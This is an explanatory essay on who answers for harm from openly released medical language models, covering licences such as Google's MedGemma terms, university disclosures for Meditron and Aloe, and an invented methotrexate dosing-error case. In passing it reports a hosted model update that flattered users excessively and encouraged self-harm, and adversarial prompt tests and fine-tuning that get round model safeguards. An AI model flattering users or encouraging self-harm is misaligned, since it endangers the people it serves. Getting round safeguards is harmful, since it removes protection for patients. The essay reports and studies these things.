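# Responsibility for harmful outputs of openly released medical language models: licences, disclosure, reporting and liability

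## Openly released medical models and the people who could answer for them

A medical language model is a program that answers questions about health in ordinary sentences. Like other large language models, it generates text by predicting likely sequences of words, without checking them against the facts. Clinicians use such models to draft notes and help decide on treatment, and some patients ask them questions directly. Some of the answers are wrong. In *Through the looking glass*, an article on the ethics of these errors, Kozlakidis, Wootton and Mayrhofer (2026) worry most about the subtle ones, since an experienced professional may quickly catch a plainly dangerous answer.

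When a company runs a medical model on its own computers, a patient harmed by it can at least find out which company it was. But many medical models are published as files that anyone may download and alter, and several people or organisations may have handled the program that gives a patient bad advice.

### What a maker releases

A language model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts and that the model uses to turn a question into an answer. An open-weight model is one whose weights other people can download and run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an international review of research on AI risks, ranks the ways of sharing a model by how open they are. Hosted services are near the closed end. The weights stay on the developer's machines, and the public can reach the model only through an app or an interface that lets other software send it requests.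 In more open releases, the developer shares the weights. For a fully open model, the developer also publishes the training data, the steps used to prepare it and the training code.

Google's MedGemma 2 is a recent open-weight medical model. Mohta and Golden (2026) announced it on 3 December 2026, in *Introducing MedGemma 2*, as a base on which developers can build clinical tools. It comes in two sizes, a larger one for hospital servers and private clouds and a smaller one for phones, tablets and laptops, including clinic workstations with no internet connection (Faisal, 2026, *Google Launches MedGemma 2, Its Most Advanced Open Health AI Model Yet*).

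Developers rarely build a medical model from scratch. They usually take a general model and train it further on medical text, in one or both of two ways. The first, continued pretraining, trains the model to predict the next word in a large collection of documents. These are typically patient records, clinical guidelines, textbooks and research papers, according to *Advances in Large Language Models for Medicine* (2025). *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (2025) reports that the documents used for Meditron, which was built on Meta's general model Llama 2, included 4.9 million full-text research articles, or 40.7 billion tokens (words and pieces of words).

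The second way, fine-tuning, uses example questions with good answers. In *MeditronFO*, Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026) at the Swiss university EPFL gathered public medical questions and 14,192 clinical guidelines. They used a larger open-weight model to generate more questions and all the answers, then fine-tuned six general models on the resulting 533,888 examples. Where they had a reference answer, they gave the larger model eight attempts to match it and dropped the example if none did.

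The training raised the average score of Apertus-70B, the largest of the six models, on five medical tests from 48.35% to 54.56%. But it lowered the model's score on IFEval, a test of how well a model follows instructions, from 63.4 to 42.9. This drop matters for responsibility because any tests the maker of the general model ran before release did not cover the model after this training.

A model can also be only partly open. One of the EPFL models comes with all its medical data and code, but it is built on Google's Gemma 3, whose original training data Google has not disclosed. Of the medical models that Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues compare, only their own versions built on Apertus, OLMo-2 and EuroLLM are fully open, including the base model. Only with these models could someone search all of the training text to learn whether a wrong dose came from it.

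### Releaser, modifier, deployer, user

Four kinds of actor stand between the first training run and the patient. Each knows something the others do not.

| Actor | Role | What they can see | What they can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releaser | Publishes a model's weights | Its own training data and tests; download counts; very little of how people use the model | Everything before release; afterwards, its documentation and the next version |
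| Modifier | Trains or alters a released model, and may publish the result | The weights, its own added data, and whatever the releaser chose to publish | How the model behaves, safeguards included |
| Deployer | Puts a model into service for others: a company, hospital or clinic | The questions and answers that pass through its system, if it keeps them | Standing instructions, filters, the version in use, and whether the service runs at all |
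| User | Prompts the model and acts on its answer: a clinician or patient | The conversation on the screen | The wording of the question, and what happens next |

One organisation can hold several of these roles. Google released Gemma, modified it to make MedGemma, and released that too. A hospital that fine-tunes a downloaded model on its own records is both modifier and deployer. A modifier that publishes its model also becomes a releaser, and it too can see little of what others do with the model. BiopharmaTrend's *Google Expands MedGemma Collection With Multimodal Health AI Models for Open Development* lists among the early testers of the first MedGemma Tap Health, a company in India, and Chang Gung Memorial Hospital in Taiwan, which was studying how the model handled medical literature in traditional Chinese.

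As the table shows, a deployer is best placed to notice a bad answer but usually cannot trace it to its source. The releaser or modifier may hold the training data that would explain the answer but never learn that anyone received it. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, add that open-weight models are often altered and redistributed many times, frequently in different countries, which makes it harder to determine who is accountable for a harm.

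### Why a releaser cannot take a model back

According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that hosts its own model can monitor use, limit it, cut off an abusive customer, update the safeguards, investigate, or shut the model down. The developer can do none of this with a copy that someone has downloaded.

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it hosted, and outside evaluation then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads a month, because existing copies would keep working even if OpenAI stopped distributing it.

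A releaser can publish a corrected version of a model but cannot make anyone install it, and a start-up that fine-tuned the old weights would have to repeat that work on the new ones. Sites that host model files, such as Hugging Face, can take a model down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a real barrier for casual users, but it does not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

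A model running on a hospital's server or a patient's laptop need not send anything back to its maker. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) suggest measures such as hidden marks that help trace altered copies and checks on publicly posted variants, but they concede that these only partly make up for the lack of monitoring. Whoever releases a model therefore learns of a bad answer mainly when someone reports it, and people disagree about whether the model itself should include a way to do so.

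Much of the writing on open-weight risk concerns people who deliberately remove safeguards, but medical harm can occur without bad intent. Tse and colleagues list two kinds of accident that are more relevant to it: fine-tuning on harmless data can erode a model's safety training, and a flaw in a popular base model spreads to the products built on it. They also say that open release shifts the burden of managing risk to users and communities. A hospital with an informatics department might be able to manage some of that risk, but it is hard to see how a patient could.

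Still, the lack of control is part of these models' appeal. A hospital may want a local model so that patient data never leaves the building. Google Research's *MedGemma* presents the frozen weights as an advantage for medicine, since a downloaded model, unlike a hosted one, will not change unexpectedly. A clinic that has tested a model can rely on having the same model next year, though it will also have the same mistakes. Tse and colleagues note that providers of hosted models also have only a narrow view of what customers finally do with the answers.

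### Four senses of responsibility

"Who is responsible?" can mean at least four things, and a person can be responsible in one sense and clear in the others.

Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame, or who ought to have acted differently. Kozlakidis and colleagues divide it among several groups. Developers should test their models and disclose the limits, deployers should validate them against clinical standards, and users should treat the output as advice. They hold that users cannot be expected to audit every claim and that developers cannot disclaim all liability, and they would rather ask how to share accountability fairly than look for one culprit. This seems right but incomplete, because their scheme does not treat people who modify a model as a separate group. They also want anyone concerned to be able to halt a deployment temporarily, as in aviation, but halting an open-weight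 model in one hospital would not stop the copies running elsewhere.

Contractual responsibility comes from a promise. A model's licence may restrict its use, as Google's does by barring direct diagnosis or treatment without regulatory approval, according to The Decoder's *Google unveils MedGemma, an open source AI model suite for medical applications*. Such promises ordinarily bind the parties who made them, and a patient who has never seen the licence is not usually one of those parties.

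Regulatory responsibility is the set of duties that public law places on people who make or run certain products, such as testing a medical device before selling it and reporting faults afterwards. A start-up can breach these duties even if its app has never given a bad answer, and the agency that enforces them can act before anyone is injured.

Legal liability is responsibility to pay for harm, and its two main forms here are negligence and strict product liability. Negligence means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. The injured person has to show that the defendant owed her a duty of care, did less than a reasonable person or firm would have done, and caused the injury as a result. Under strict product liability, she has to show that a product was defective and that the defect hurt her, and the maker has to pay even if it took reasonable care. A drug company that runs an excellent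 factory but ships one contaminated bottle may therefore defeat a negligence claim and still be held strictly liable.

Negligence and strict liability lead to different arguments about a language model. A negligence case depends on the defendant's conduct, including which tests it ran, what it warned of and what it did once it knew of a problem. A strict liability case depends on whether the model or the app itself was defective, which is hard to define for a program that everyone knows will sometimes be wrong. It is unclear, for example, whether a program that gives a dangerous dose once in ten thousand answers is defective or simply performing as such programs do. Strict liability also requires deciding whether a free file of weights is a product at all, and which of the people who worked on it counts as its maker.

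### The methotrexate example

In this invented case, a company releases a general language model with open weights. A university trains it further on medical text and publishes the result. A start-up builds a health app on the university's model, and a clinic offers the app to its patients. One patient has been prescribed methotrexate, a drug that suppresses the immune system, for rheumatoid arthritis. Her dose is 15 mg once a week. She asks the app how to take her tablets and receives instructions to take 15 mg every day. She follows them and falls ill.

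Taking 15 mg daily adds up to 105 mg a week, seven times what her doctor intended, or 42 of the 2.5 mg tablets sold in the United States instead of six. The American label, *Methotrexate tablets, for oral use* (FDA, revised May 2026), gives a starting dose of 7.5 mg once weekly for rheumatoid arthritis. It warns that taking more than 20 mg a week raises the risk of serious reactions, including bone marrow that fails to make enough blood cells. Its boxed warning, the most prominent kind, states that mistaken daily use has caused deaths.

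People also make this error without software. *Atypical Vesicular Skin Eruption Following a Low-Dose Methotrexate Dosing Error* (London, Frasier and colleagues, 2026) reports on a 68-year-old woman who took her weekly 15 mg dose on five consecutive days and spent four days in hospital with severe mouth ulcers. She improved with treatment, but in a group of 28 patients hospitalised with low-dose methotrexate poisoning, cited in the same paper, a quarter died. The paper also cites a study of 54 dosing errors in which no patient suffered organ damage from a total below 37.5 mg or from fewer than three consecutive days of doses. The invented patient passes both thresholds on the third day, so anyone who might catch the mistake has very little time.

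The mistake is also easy to overlook, because fifteen milligrams is a normal dose and only the interval is wrong. In its September 2020 notice, *Methotrexate once-weekly for autoimmune diseases*, the British medicines regulator points out that some cancer treatments call for daily methotrexate, so the medical text used to train a model may well have included both schedules. The regulator had found such errors at every step of care, from prescribing and dispensing to conversations with patients.

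The example leaves open where the error began. The general model may have contained it already. The university may have introduced it through its training data. When one clinician checked 60 items from an early version of the EPFL training set, 16.7% failed, and the team then changed its process. The start-up may have lost the word "weekly" when it shortened the model's answers, or the clinic may have ignored an earlier complaint. The patient may not have said what she was taking the drug for.

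In a variant of this case, the patient downloads the university's model herself, without an app or a clinic, and runs it on a laptop with no internet connection. She asks the same question and gets the same answer. Nobody has put the model into service for her, so there is no deployer, and any record of the exchange is only on her laptop.

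## Google's MedGemma terms: responsibility assigned by licence

A developer that cannot monitor or recall a model after releasing it can still set conditions for obtaining it. Google sets MedGemma's conditions in its *Health AI Developer Foundations Terms of Use*, which cover the company's whole collection of open health models (HAI-DEF). Anyone who uses, copies, modifies or distributes these models, or a model derived from them, accepts the terms by doing so. Most developers probably encounter the terms on Hugging Face, where, according to Google's *MedGemma model card*, they must log in and click to agree before downloading. Requests are processed immediately, which leaves no time to check whether the person runs a hospital or has any medical training.

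### What a developer agrees to

The terms define "clinical use" as any use in diagnosing or treating patients, including in research studies. They do not ban it, although The Decoder's account of the licence suggests they do. The phrase appears again only in the definition of "health regulatory authorization", which means whatever approval a country requires for research, clinical use or sale. A developer who copies or distributes the model must seek that approval "when applicable", so Google adds no requirement where the law has none. The terms require the developer to "seek" approval, not to obtain it, but a separate clause forbids any use that breaks the law. That clause would cover a developer who applied for approval and then sold the product without waiting for it.

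In Google's terms, "distribution" covers both handing over the model files and letting other people use the model through a website or app, which Google calls a hosted service. In both cases, the distributor must give recipients a copy of the terms and include the use restrictions as an enforceable provision in its own agreement with them. It must also mark modified files as modified. Anyone who hands over files must add a short notice that names the terms. Hugging Face's *Gemma3 / Notice*, for example, consists of two sentences, each with the address of a set of Google terms.

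Most of the restrictions are in Google's *Health AI Developer Foundations Prohibited Use Policy*, much of which concerns crime, harassment and sexual content. The bans relevant to medicine are on practising a profession without a licence, making misleading claims of expertise in health, and making automated decisions that affect people's rights or well-being, with healthcare as one of the examples. Google put the ban on automated decisions in a list of content "intended to misinform, misrepresent or mislead", so a start-up whose app makes such decisions without misleading anyone could argue that the ban does not apply to it. This ban is the nearest provision in the 2024 text to the explicit prohibition on autonomous clinical deployment that Yesil (2026) describes in *MedGemma 2 Brings Tool-Use to Health AI*, but it is much less explicit.

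Google also forbids any use that could lead a health regulator to treat Google as the "manufacturer" of a medical device. This is an odd thing for a developer to promise, because regulators decide who the manufacturer is under device law, and a private contract does not bind them. The clause still lets Google end the licence and claim its costs if a developer's product draws Google into a regulatory case.

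### Who pays when an answer does harm

The terms make the developer and its users, who can include patients, "solely responsible" for the model's outputs and for what anyone does with them. Google provides the model "as is", without a warranty that it is fit for a particular purpose, and the developer assumes all the risks of using or distributing it. The developer also agrees that Google is not giving medical advice or health care by supplying the model.

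Google's clause excludes damages as far as the law allows, rather than capping them at a maximum sum. The exclusion applies to damages of every kind under every legal theory, including negligence and product liability, but only to those owed to "you", the person who accepted the terms. On the face of it, a start-up that accepted the terms cannot recover from Google money it loses because MedGemma gave a wrong dose. The clause does not exclude damages owed to a patient who never accepted the terms.

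Google relies on an indemnity to protect itself against the patient's claim. The developer promises to defend Google and to pay its liabilities, legal fees and other costs in any proceeding arising from the developer's breach of the terms, its gross negligence or wilful misconduct, its modifications infringing someone's rights, or its use of the model injuring anyone. The part about injury matters most here because it applies even if the developer did nothing wrong. "Use" includes modifying and distributing, so a university that publishes a retrained MedGemma could owe Google the cost of an injury to a patient unknown to the university.

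Google's general-purpose models come with lighter terms. The *Gemma Terms of Use*, last modified in April 2026, impose the same duty to pass on restrictions and the same exclusion of damages as the health terms, but contain no indemnity, manufacturer clause or duty to seek regulatory approval. Google evidently added these for health models. Gemma 4 is under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, while MedGemma 2, which Google built on Gemma 4, is under the health terms, as Faisal reports. A developer can therefore avoid the indemnity by doing its own medical training on Gemma 4, but Google will not have tested the resulting model.

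Google may restrict use of the model "remotely or otherwise", even by people who already have it, if it reasonably believes that someone has violated the terms. It may also end the licence, either for a breach or because it reasonably concludes that a regulator may treat Google as a manufacturer because of the developer's use. The developer must then delete every copy, including derived models. The clauses on outputs, warranty, damages and indemnity still apply after termination, so a developer that no longer has the model can still have to indemnify Google for an injury.

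### The terms since 2024 and the current model pages

Google dated the terms 15 November 2024, six months before it released the first MedGemma, and the text was the same in July 2026. According to Faisal, MedGemma 2 also comes under the HAI-DEF terms and a use policy, which users must again click through on Hugging Face to get the model. Google reserves the right to update the use policy, and the terms refer to the policy by its web address, so it is unclear whether someone who has already downloaded the model must obey rules that Google adds later.

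Google's plainest warnings about medical use are outside the contract. Google DeepMind describes MedGemma's outputs as preliminary and not intended to directly inform diagnosis, treatment recommendations or patient management, on a page that also lists support for triage and clinical decisions among the model's uses. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 reports in *Google推出新一代醫療AI開放模型MedGemma 2 可查病歷、分析醫療影像 手機也能離線執行* (2026) that Google repeated the warning for MedGemma 2. But the terms incorporate only the use policy, and their last clause makes them the whole agreement, so ignoring the warning does not in itself break the contract. Google Research tells developers that they are free to pursue any use case that adheres to the terms. The warning may matter more to a regulator deciding what the model is for, or to a court deciding whether Google warned people of a danger.

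Google's *MedGemma 1 model card* also describes tests for child safety, content safety, representational harms such as stereotyping, and general medical harms. It reports safe levels of performance on the first three and does not name medical harms in the results, though it adds that the model produced "minimal policy violations". The tests used mainly English prompts. The summary does not state how often the model gave dangerous medical answers, which a developer who has accepted sole responsibility for outputs would want to know.

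### Three other licences

Apache 2.0 is a standard open-source licence, which Google also uses for the HAI-DEF code. Anyone who passes on software or a model under it must include the licence, keep the existing notices and mark the files they changed. The licence has no use restrictions to pass on. It disclaims warranties and excludes damages much as the MedGemma terms do, but a recipient owes no indemnity for injuries. The one exception is that a distributor who chooses to offer customers a warranty or an indemnity must protect earlier contributors from any resulting liability.

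Meta's licence for Llama 3.1, from July 2024, is closer to Google's. A distributor must supply a copy of the licence, display the words "Built with Llama", and start the name of any model trained from Meta's with "Llama". The licence incorporates an acceptable use policy that bans the unlicensed practice of medicine and requires developers to tell end users about known dangers of their systems. Meta also takes a broader indemnity than Google's, covering any third-party claim related to the use or distribution of the model. Its policy gives addresses for reporting bugs and risky outputs, which Google's health terms and use policy do not.

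A responsible-AI licence, or RAIL, lets people use and share a model freely except for a list of banned purposes. BigScience, an international research collaboration, wrote an early one in 2022 for its language model BLOOM. It bans using the model to give medical advice or interpret medical results. Anyone who redistributes BLOOM or a derivative must make the restrictions an enforceable part of their own agreement. Google's wording of this requirement is nearly the same, as is its right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", so Google seems to have borrowed from licences of this type. Unlike BigScience, however, Google wants developers to build medical products with its model and to carry the risk.

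| Licence | What must pass to the next recipient | Limits on medical use | Indemnity for injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | The licence, existing notices, marks on changed files | None | None, unless a distributor offers its own warranty or indemnity |
| Llama 3.1 | The licence and its use policy, credit to Llama | No unlicensed practice; known dangers disclosed to end users | Yes, for any related third-party claim |
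| BigScience RAIL | The licence, with its restrictions made enforceable | No medical advice or interpretation of results | None, with the same exception as Apache 2.0 |
| MedGemma (HAI-DEF) | The terms, with the restrictions made enforceable, and marks on changed files | No unlicensed practice or automated healthcare decisions; approval sought where the law requires it | Yes, even without fault by the developer |

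Apart from Meta's rule on known dangers, none of these licences requires a distributor to pass on test results, complaints or faults discovered since release, which the next recipient would most need to judge the model. The legal text can also get lost. The Indian government's AI catalogue lists Google's *MedGemma-4b-it* with the licence given only as "Other". On Hugging Face, another account has uploaded its own copy of MedGemma 1.5, with Google's *MedGemma 1.5 model card* attached. Google's terms permit such copies if the uploader meets the conditions, but 自由時報 reports more than 1,000 derived models in circulation, and some uploaders have probably missed a condition.

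### What a contract can and cannot do

Google's terms treat use as agreement, even use through a hosted service, so on a literal reading a patient who types a question into a MedGemma app has accepted them, even if she has never seen them. American courts usually require more than use. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), a federal appeals court refused to hold an online shopper to terms that the shop had merely linked to on its website, because he had not known of them and had done nothing to accept them. A clinic's patient is in much the same position if nobody showed her Google's terms. A developer who clicked to agree on Hugging Face would find it much harder to argue that the terms are not binding.

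Even a patient's signature may not make a waiver of negligence claims enforceable in medicine. Google chose California law for its terms, and in *Tunkl v. Regents of the University of California* (1963) the state's supreme court struck down a form in which hospital patients gave up negligence claims as a condition of admission. The court reasoned partly that a person in need of treatment has no real power to bargain. It is uncertain whether a court would extend this to a free file that a patient chooses to download, since few people need the file in the way they need a hospital bed. European product liability law is stricter and does not let a maker exclude its liability to an injured person by contract.

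The indemnity lets Google recover from the developer any damages it pays to a patient. The patient can still sue Google, and Google would owe her the same amount if she won. If a court awarded her $2 million against Google and the developer had only $200,000, Google would bear most of the loss. State law often prevents American public universities from giving open-ended indemnities, and Google's clause makes an exception where the law forbids one.

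The developer may also dispute what the indemnity covers. California courts have generally been reluctant to apply an indemnity to harm caused by the protected company's active negligence when the clause does not mention that company's own negligence. Google's clause does not mention Google's negligence, so a start-up could argue that it owes nothing for a mistake Google made in training the model, even though the clause covers injuries that were not the start-up's fault.

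Google can restrict use remotely where it runs the model, as it does for customers of its cloud service, but it cannot switch off an offline copy. If it terminates the licence, it depends on developers to delete their own copies. It could sue a developer who refused, but it would first have to learn that the copy existed.

It is also doubtful whether the terms bind people who get the weights from someone else and agree to nothing. Google's definition of its models covers the weights "regardless of the source" of the copy, but a definition in a contract does not bind someone who never entered into that contract. Google would then need to rely on some other right, most obviously copyright. It is unsettled whether copyright protects model weights, which are numbers that an automatic process produced.

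### The case for the terms and the case against them

Google has a reasonable argument for dividing responsibility this way. It gives the model away, and 自由時報 reports that more than 60,000 users have downloaded MedGemma models over 10 million times. No releaser could inspect every use. The developer chooses the task and the patients, and decides whether a clinician checks the answers. The developer can therefore reduce the risk from those choices far better than Google can, and a promise to pay for injuries gives the developer a reason to test.

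A releaser that faced unlimited claims over products that strangers built might also keep its medical models on its own servers, which would be a loss. 自由時報 reports that Jacaranda Health, a medical organisation, has fine-tuned MedGemma so that its text-message service for mothers in Tanzania works in local languages, and that nursing staff approve the advice. The Decoder's *Google's MedGemma 1.5 brings 3D CT and MRI analysis* reports that Taiwan's health insurer has used MedGemma on more than 30,000 pathology reports from lung cancer surgery.

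The argument is strongest for organisations that have the staff and money to test a model. A large hospital can put thousands of drug questions to MedGemma and have pharmacists mark the answers. A two-person start-up or a rural clinic accepts the same indemnity but can do very little such testing. All of these organisations also know less about the model than Google, which has the training data and the full results of its safety tests. Google does not promise in the terms to tell anyone about faults it finds later.

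The larger version of MedGemma 2 scored 72.8% on MedCalc-Bench Verified, a test of clinical calculations, and the smaller version scored 59.1%, 自由時報 reports. Many phones and offline workstations would need a compressed build of the smaller version, for which Google has published no accuracy scores. Faisal concludes that teams shipping this build will have to run their own tests. Clinics with the least equipment therefore get a weaker and less documented model under the same licence terms as a university hospital.

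A fairer division would assign responsibility according to what each party knew or could have found out. Developers would answer for the use they chose and the changes they made, and the releaser for faults that it knew about or that only it could have found. Short of that, a releaser could promise in its licence to publish the faults it learns of. This would cost Google much less than paying for injuries, and it would give the small clinic some of the information it cannot produce itself.

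### The methotrexate example under the terms

Suppose the university in the methotrexate example had started from MedGemma. It distributes a derivative when it publishes its retrained model, so it has to pass on Google's terms and restrictions. The start-up also distributes a derivative because its app is a hosted service, and the clinic arguably does too when it offers the app to its patients. If the patient sues Google over the daily 15 mg doses, Google can ask the university, the start-up and the clinic to pay for its defence, regardless of which of them left out the word "weekly".

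The start-up has agreed that Google owes it no damages, even if the patient sues it. In that case, the start-up can recover from the university only if the university promised something in its own licence or is liable to it under the general law. Universities that give models away have little reason to promise anything. Google's indemnity protects only Google, its affiliates and its staff, so it does not cover a claim by the patient against the university. The university may add its own indemnity, but it has to decide this before it publishes the model.

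The start-up may also have broken the terms. An app that tells a patient how to take a dangerous drug, with no clinician involved, looks much like the unlicensed practice of medicine or an automated healthcare decision, and it may have needed an approval that the start-up never sought. The case for a breach would be much weaker if the clinic's doctors had reviewed each answer. The indemnity could apply either way, because the promise to cover injuries does not depend on a breach.

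The law of negligence and product liability determines whether the patient has a claim, and against whom. The contracts mainly affect who bears the loss afterwards. If the start-up has no money, she has more reason to pursue Google, which would then have little prospect of recovering its losses from the start-up.

The patient who downloads the university's model to her laptop is in a worse position. If she clicked to accept the terms, she took on a developer's obligations, including sole responsibility for the answer she received, and agreed that Google owes her no damages. Read literally, the indemnity also requires her to cover Google's costs if her use of the model injures "any person", including herself. A California court might well refuse to enforce that against a sick person who wanted to know how to take her tablets. But she would have to bring the dispute to find out, and the terms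 require her to do so in Santa Clara County, California, wherever she lives.

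## Meditron and Aloe: what university releasers disclose, and what outside tests find

Google's licence moves the risk of MedGemma onto developers but gives them little help in judging how large that risk is. Two public research groups in Europe have concentrated on disclosure instead. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center published an assessment of the harm its Aloe models could do, and EPFL published nearly everything that went into its latest Meditron models. A hospital or start-up that reads this material carefully can learn a good deal about what might go wrong, but much less about who is supposed to prevent it.

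### Aloe's risk assessment

Garcia-Gasulla, Bayarri-Planas and colleagues (2025), in *The Aloe Family Recipe for Open and Specialized Healthcare LLMs*, fine-tuned Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 on about two million examples, four-fifths of them medical. They released the four resulting models with the training data and an assessment of risks specific to healthcare. They also graded their own models and nine earlier ones on risk assessment, and gave only Aloe an unqualified "yes". By their grading, three of the earlier models had a minimal assessment (Meditron, BioMistral and HuatuoGPT-o1) and six had none (MedAlpaca, PMC-LLaMA, MMed-LLM-2, OpenBioLLM, UltraMedical and Med42).

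The assessment follows six steps that Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) for estimating marginal risk, the risk that an open model adds to what people can already do with closed models or older tools such as web search. An open model that describes a dangerous virus adds little risk if the same description is on Wikipedia. Kapoor and colleagues thought people disagreed about open models partly because they skipped different parts of the reasoning. They found the risk analysis complete in only one of seven earlier studies of misuse.

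They also analysed two cases themselves. Open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, where defenders can use the same tools as attackers. The added risk was considerable for sexual images of real people, because anyone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person and easily get round its safeguards.

The table below gives the Aloe team's answers for a swindler who uses the model to pose as a doctor.

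| Step | Question | Answer for impersonation of a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who could do what, and with what resources? | Someone after money, or with an interest in a patient's care, sends convincing medical text and hides that a model wrote it. This takes some initial trust, such as a fake clinic website, and a fast enough computer for live chat |
| Existing risk | How common is the harm already? | People all over the world practise medicine without training and make millions of dollars from it |
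| Existing defences | What limits it now? | Medical associations certify doctors, and the public learns to rely on certified ones |
| Marginal risk | What does the open model add? | Impersonation becomes easier wherever doctor and patient do not meet in person |
| New defences | How could society respond? | Public education, face-to-face visits for important decisions, checks that a human is replying, compulsory labels and hidden marks on AI-generated text |
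| Uncertainty | What does the analysis assume? | That the fraud stays in digital text and that the model's speed limits it; faster models and speech could spread it further |

The Aloe assessment's answer on marginal risk is its weakest, because it offers only a prediction where Kapoor and colleagues ask for evidence. The prediction may well be right, but a swindler does not need open weights. Ogundoyin, Ikram and Masood (2026), in *Do No Harm?*, found 6,233 medical chatbots in OpenAI's GPT Store, where people publish customised versions of ChatGPT. They had an AI model compare the names, descriptions and suggested questions of 1,500 of them with OpenAI's usage policies, and 49.8% scored above their threshold for misuse. One of their examples of a misleading name is "Instant Diagnosis AI". If a swindler can already do this on a hosted service, the main difference with Aloe is that no company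 can close the account.

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also copied the assessment unchanged from their 2024 paper on Aloe Alpha, a smaller predecessor. They had since added models with 70 and 72 billion parameters, which can presumably imitate doctors more convincingly.

A more basic problem is that Kapoor and colleagues designed the steps for intentional misuse, which suits the case of a fake doctor but fits ordinary medical error poorly. The Aloe assessment also covers access to information on dangerous substances and medical decisions made without a professional. The second risk is very close to the methotrexate case, but the team filled in the form's entry for "malicious actors" with "Anyone without sufficient knowledge of the limitations of healthcare LLMs". The patient who took her tablets every day would therefore count as malicious. The assessment has no separate entry for a sensible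 question that gets a wrong answer, which is probably how a medical model will do most of its harm.

The team's proposed defences against unsupervised use include public education, warnings in the model's answers, filters, and a second model that detects requests likely to lead to self-medication. These are reasonable, but the team does not assign them to anyone in its assessment. The Barcelona team could train the model to give warnings, but only a deployer could make sure the second model was running.

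Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues acknowledge that their risk assessment assumes the patient could see a doctor instead. Many people cannot, and for some of them the alternative to a medical model may be no advice at all. The team says the risk would need reassessing in such cases. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge a related limit, that their steps do not weigh the benefits of a release against its risks and so cannot settle whether to release a model.

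The Aloe team also tested its models on a standard set of prompts written to trick models into unsafe answers. The 70-billion-parameter Aloe gave an unsafe answer 7% of the time, compared with 15% for Meta's own version of the same base model. The 8-billion-parameter Aloe, which a clinic with one modest computer would use, did worse than Meta's version, at 22% compared with 17%.

In another test, 49 healthcare professionals read health questions from Reddit and chose between pairs of answers. Their 695 choices showed no significant preference between Aloe and the general models. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues conclude that general models can already give reliable advice on simple questions. But the evaluators only said which answer they preferred, so both answers in a pair could have been wrong.

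### What an auditor can check in MeditronFO

EPFL released the first Meditron in 2023. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues list its training data as released, but Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues, who work at EPFL, list them as not released. The status of MeditronFO (FO stands for "fully open") is clearer, because anyone can download its training examples, the instructions that generated them, the code and the training settings.

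An auditor can search the examples for a wrong dose and see where the medical knowledge came from. Of the 14,192 guidelines behind part of the data, 7,216 come from the drug information website Drugs.com, 1,656 from the British institute NICE, and 223 from the World Health Organization. A doctor might not expect half of a set of "clinical practice guidelines" to come from Drugs.com.

When EPFL announced the models, it said there were more than 46,000 guidelines and described the generated data as clinician-reviewed. According to the paper, four clinicians looked at early examples and rewrote the instructions for generating questions, and one clinician checked 60 items. The announcement may refer to an older collection of guidelines, but readers can notice the difference only because Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues listed their sources.

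The published method also reveals a weakness in the filter, which drops an example if gpt-oss-120b does not match its reference answer. The same model wrote the reference answers for the questions based on guidelines. Among those questions, the filter removes the ones the model answers inconsistently but keeps any it gets wrong the same way every time. The open-ended questions and invented patient cases had no reference answers, so the team did not filter them this way.

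Test scores are easier to trust when outsiders can see the training data, because a model trained on the test questions will do well on the test. The EPFL team removed 4,197 examples that overlapped with its tests, and outsiders can check the data for any it missed.

An auditor with some computing power can go further and test whether a group of training examples caused a bad answer, by deleting them, retraining the model and seeing whether the bad answer disappears. Repeating the test is wise, because two runs of the same recipe give slightly different models. Training the smaller Apertus version took 7 GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for seven hours), and the larger version took 199. Nobody outside Google can do this with MedGemma, because Google has not released the medical training data.

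Even MeditronFO's disclosure is incomplete. Many guideline publishers do not allow redistribution, so EPFL released the generated questions, a list of sources and its collection code, but not the guidelines. An auditor has to collect the guidelines again, and the web pages may have changed. OpenAI has not published the training data of gpt-oss-120b, so if that model introduced a mistake, an auditor can find it among the MeditronFO examples but cannot trace it further back.

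### The audit of the training data

The clinician checked 60 items from the earlier corpus and found a factual error in six and an unsafe recommendation in four. The clinician rejected ten items, but the sample was so small that the true share of bad items could plausibly have been from 9% to 28%. The team then regenerated incomplete answers and introduced its filter.

For the later corpus, the team relied on two AI judges, Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma 4. Each read about 200 items from each of the corpus's four parts. Weighted by the size of the parts, the flag rates were 12.2% for Gemini and 9.7% for Gemma. At those rates, about 52,000 to 65,000 training examples across the whole corpus would be flagged. A flag does not prove an error, but the team trained on the corpus without filtering out such examples and left that for future work.

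The team also gave the judges the 60 items the clinician had reviewed. Gemini flagged nine of the ten items the clinician had rejected and 17 of the 50 the clinician had accepted. Gemma flagged eight and 11. Both did much worse at identifying what was wrong. Each found only three of the six factual errors and one of the four hallucinations (fabricated statements). These numbers are tiny, but an AI judge seems better at spotting a badly made item than a false statement, such as a wrong dosing interval, in a well-made one.

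It would be unfair to hold these figures against EPFL alone, because Google has published no error rate for MedGemma's medical training data, and that rate may be no lower. A hospital that chose the model with the fewest disclosed errors would tend to favour developers that had checked less thoroughly.

### "Not intended for clinical use"

Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues state that the models are not intended for clinical use and that they have no evidence on the models' performance in real clinical work, patient outcomes, safety in deployment or calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right). This disclosure is more useful than a general caution because it lists the missing evidence.

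A reader can still ignore this warning. The Apertus versions have a permissive licence with no restrictions on use, so a clinic that offers one to patients does not breach its terms with EPFL. If an injured patient sued for negligence, though, a clinic that had read the warning would find it hard to argue that it had good reason to think the model was safe. Such warnings also tend to help the defence of whoever gave them.

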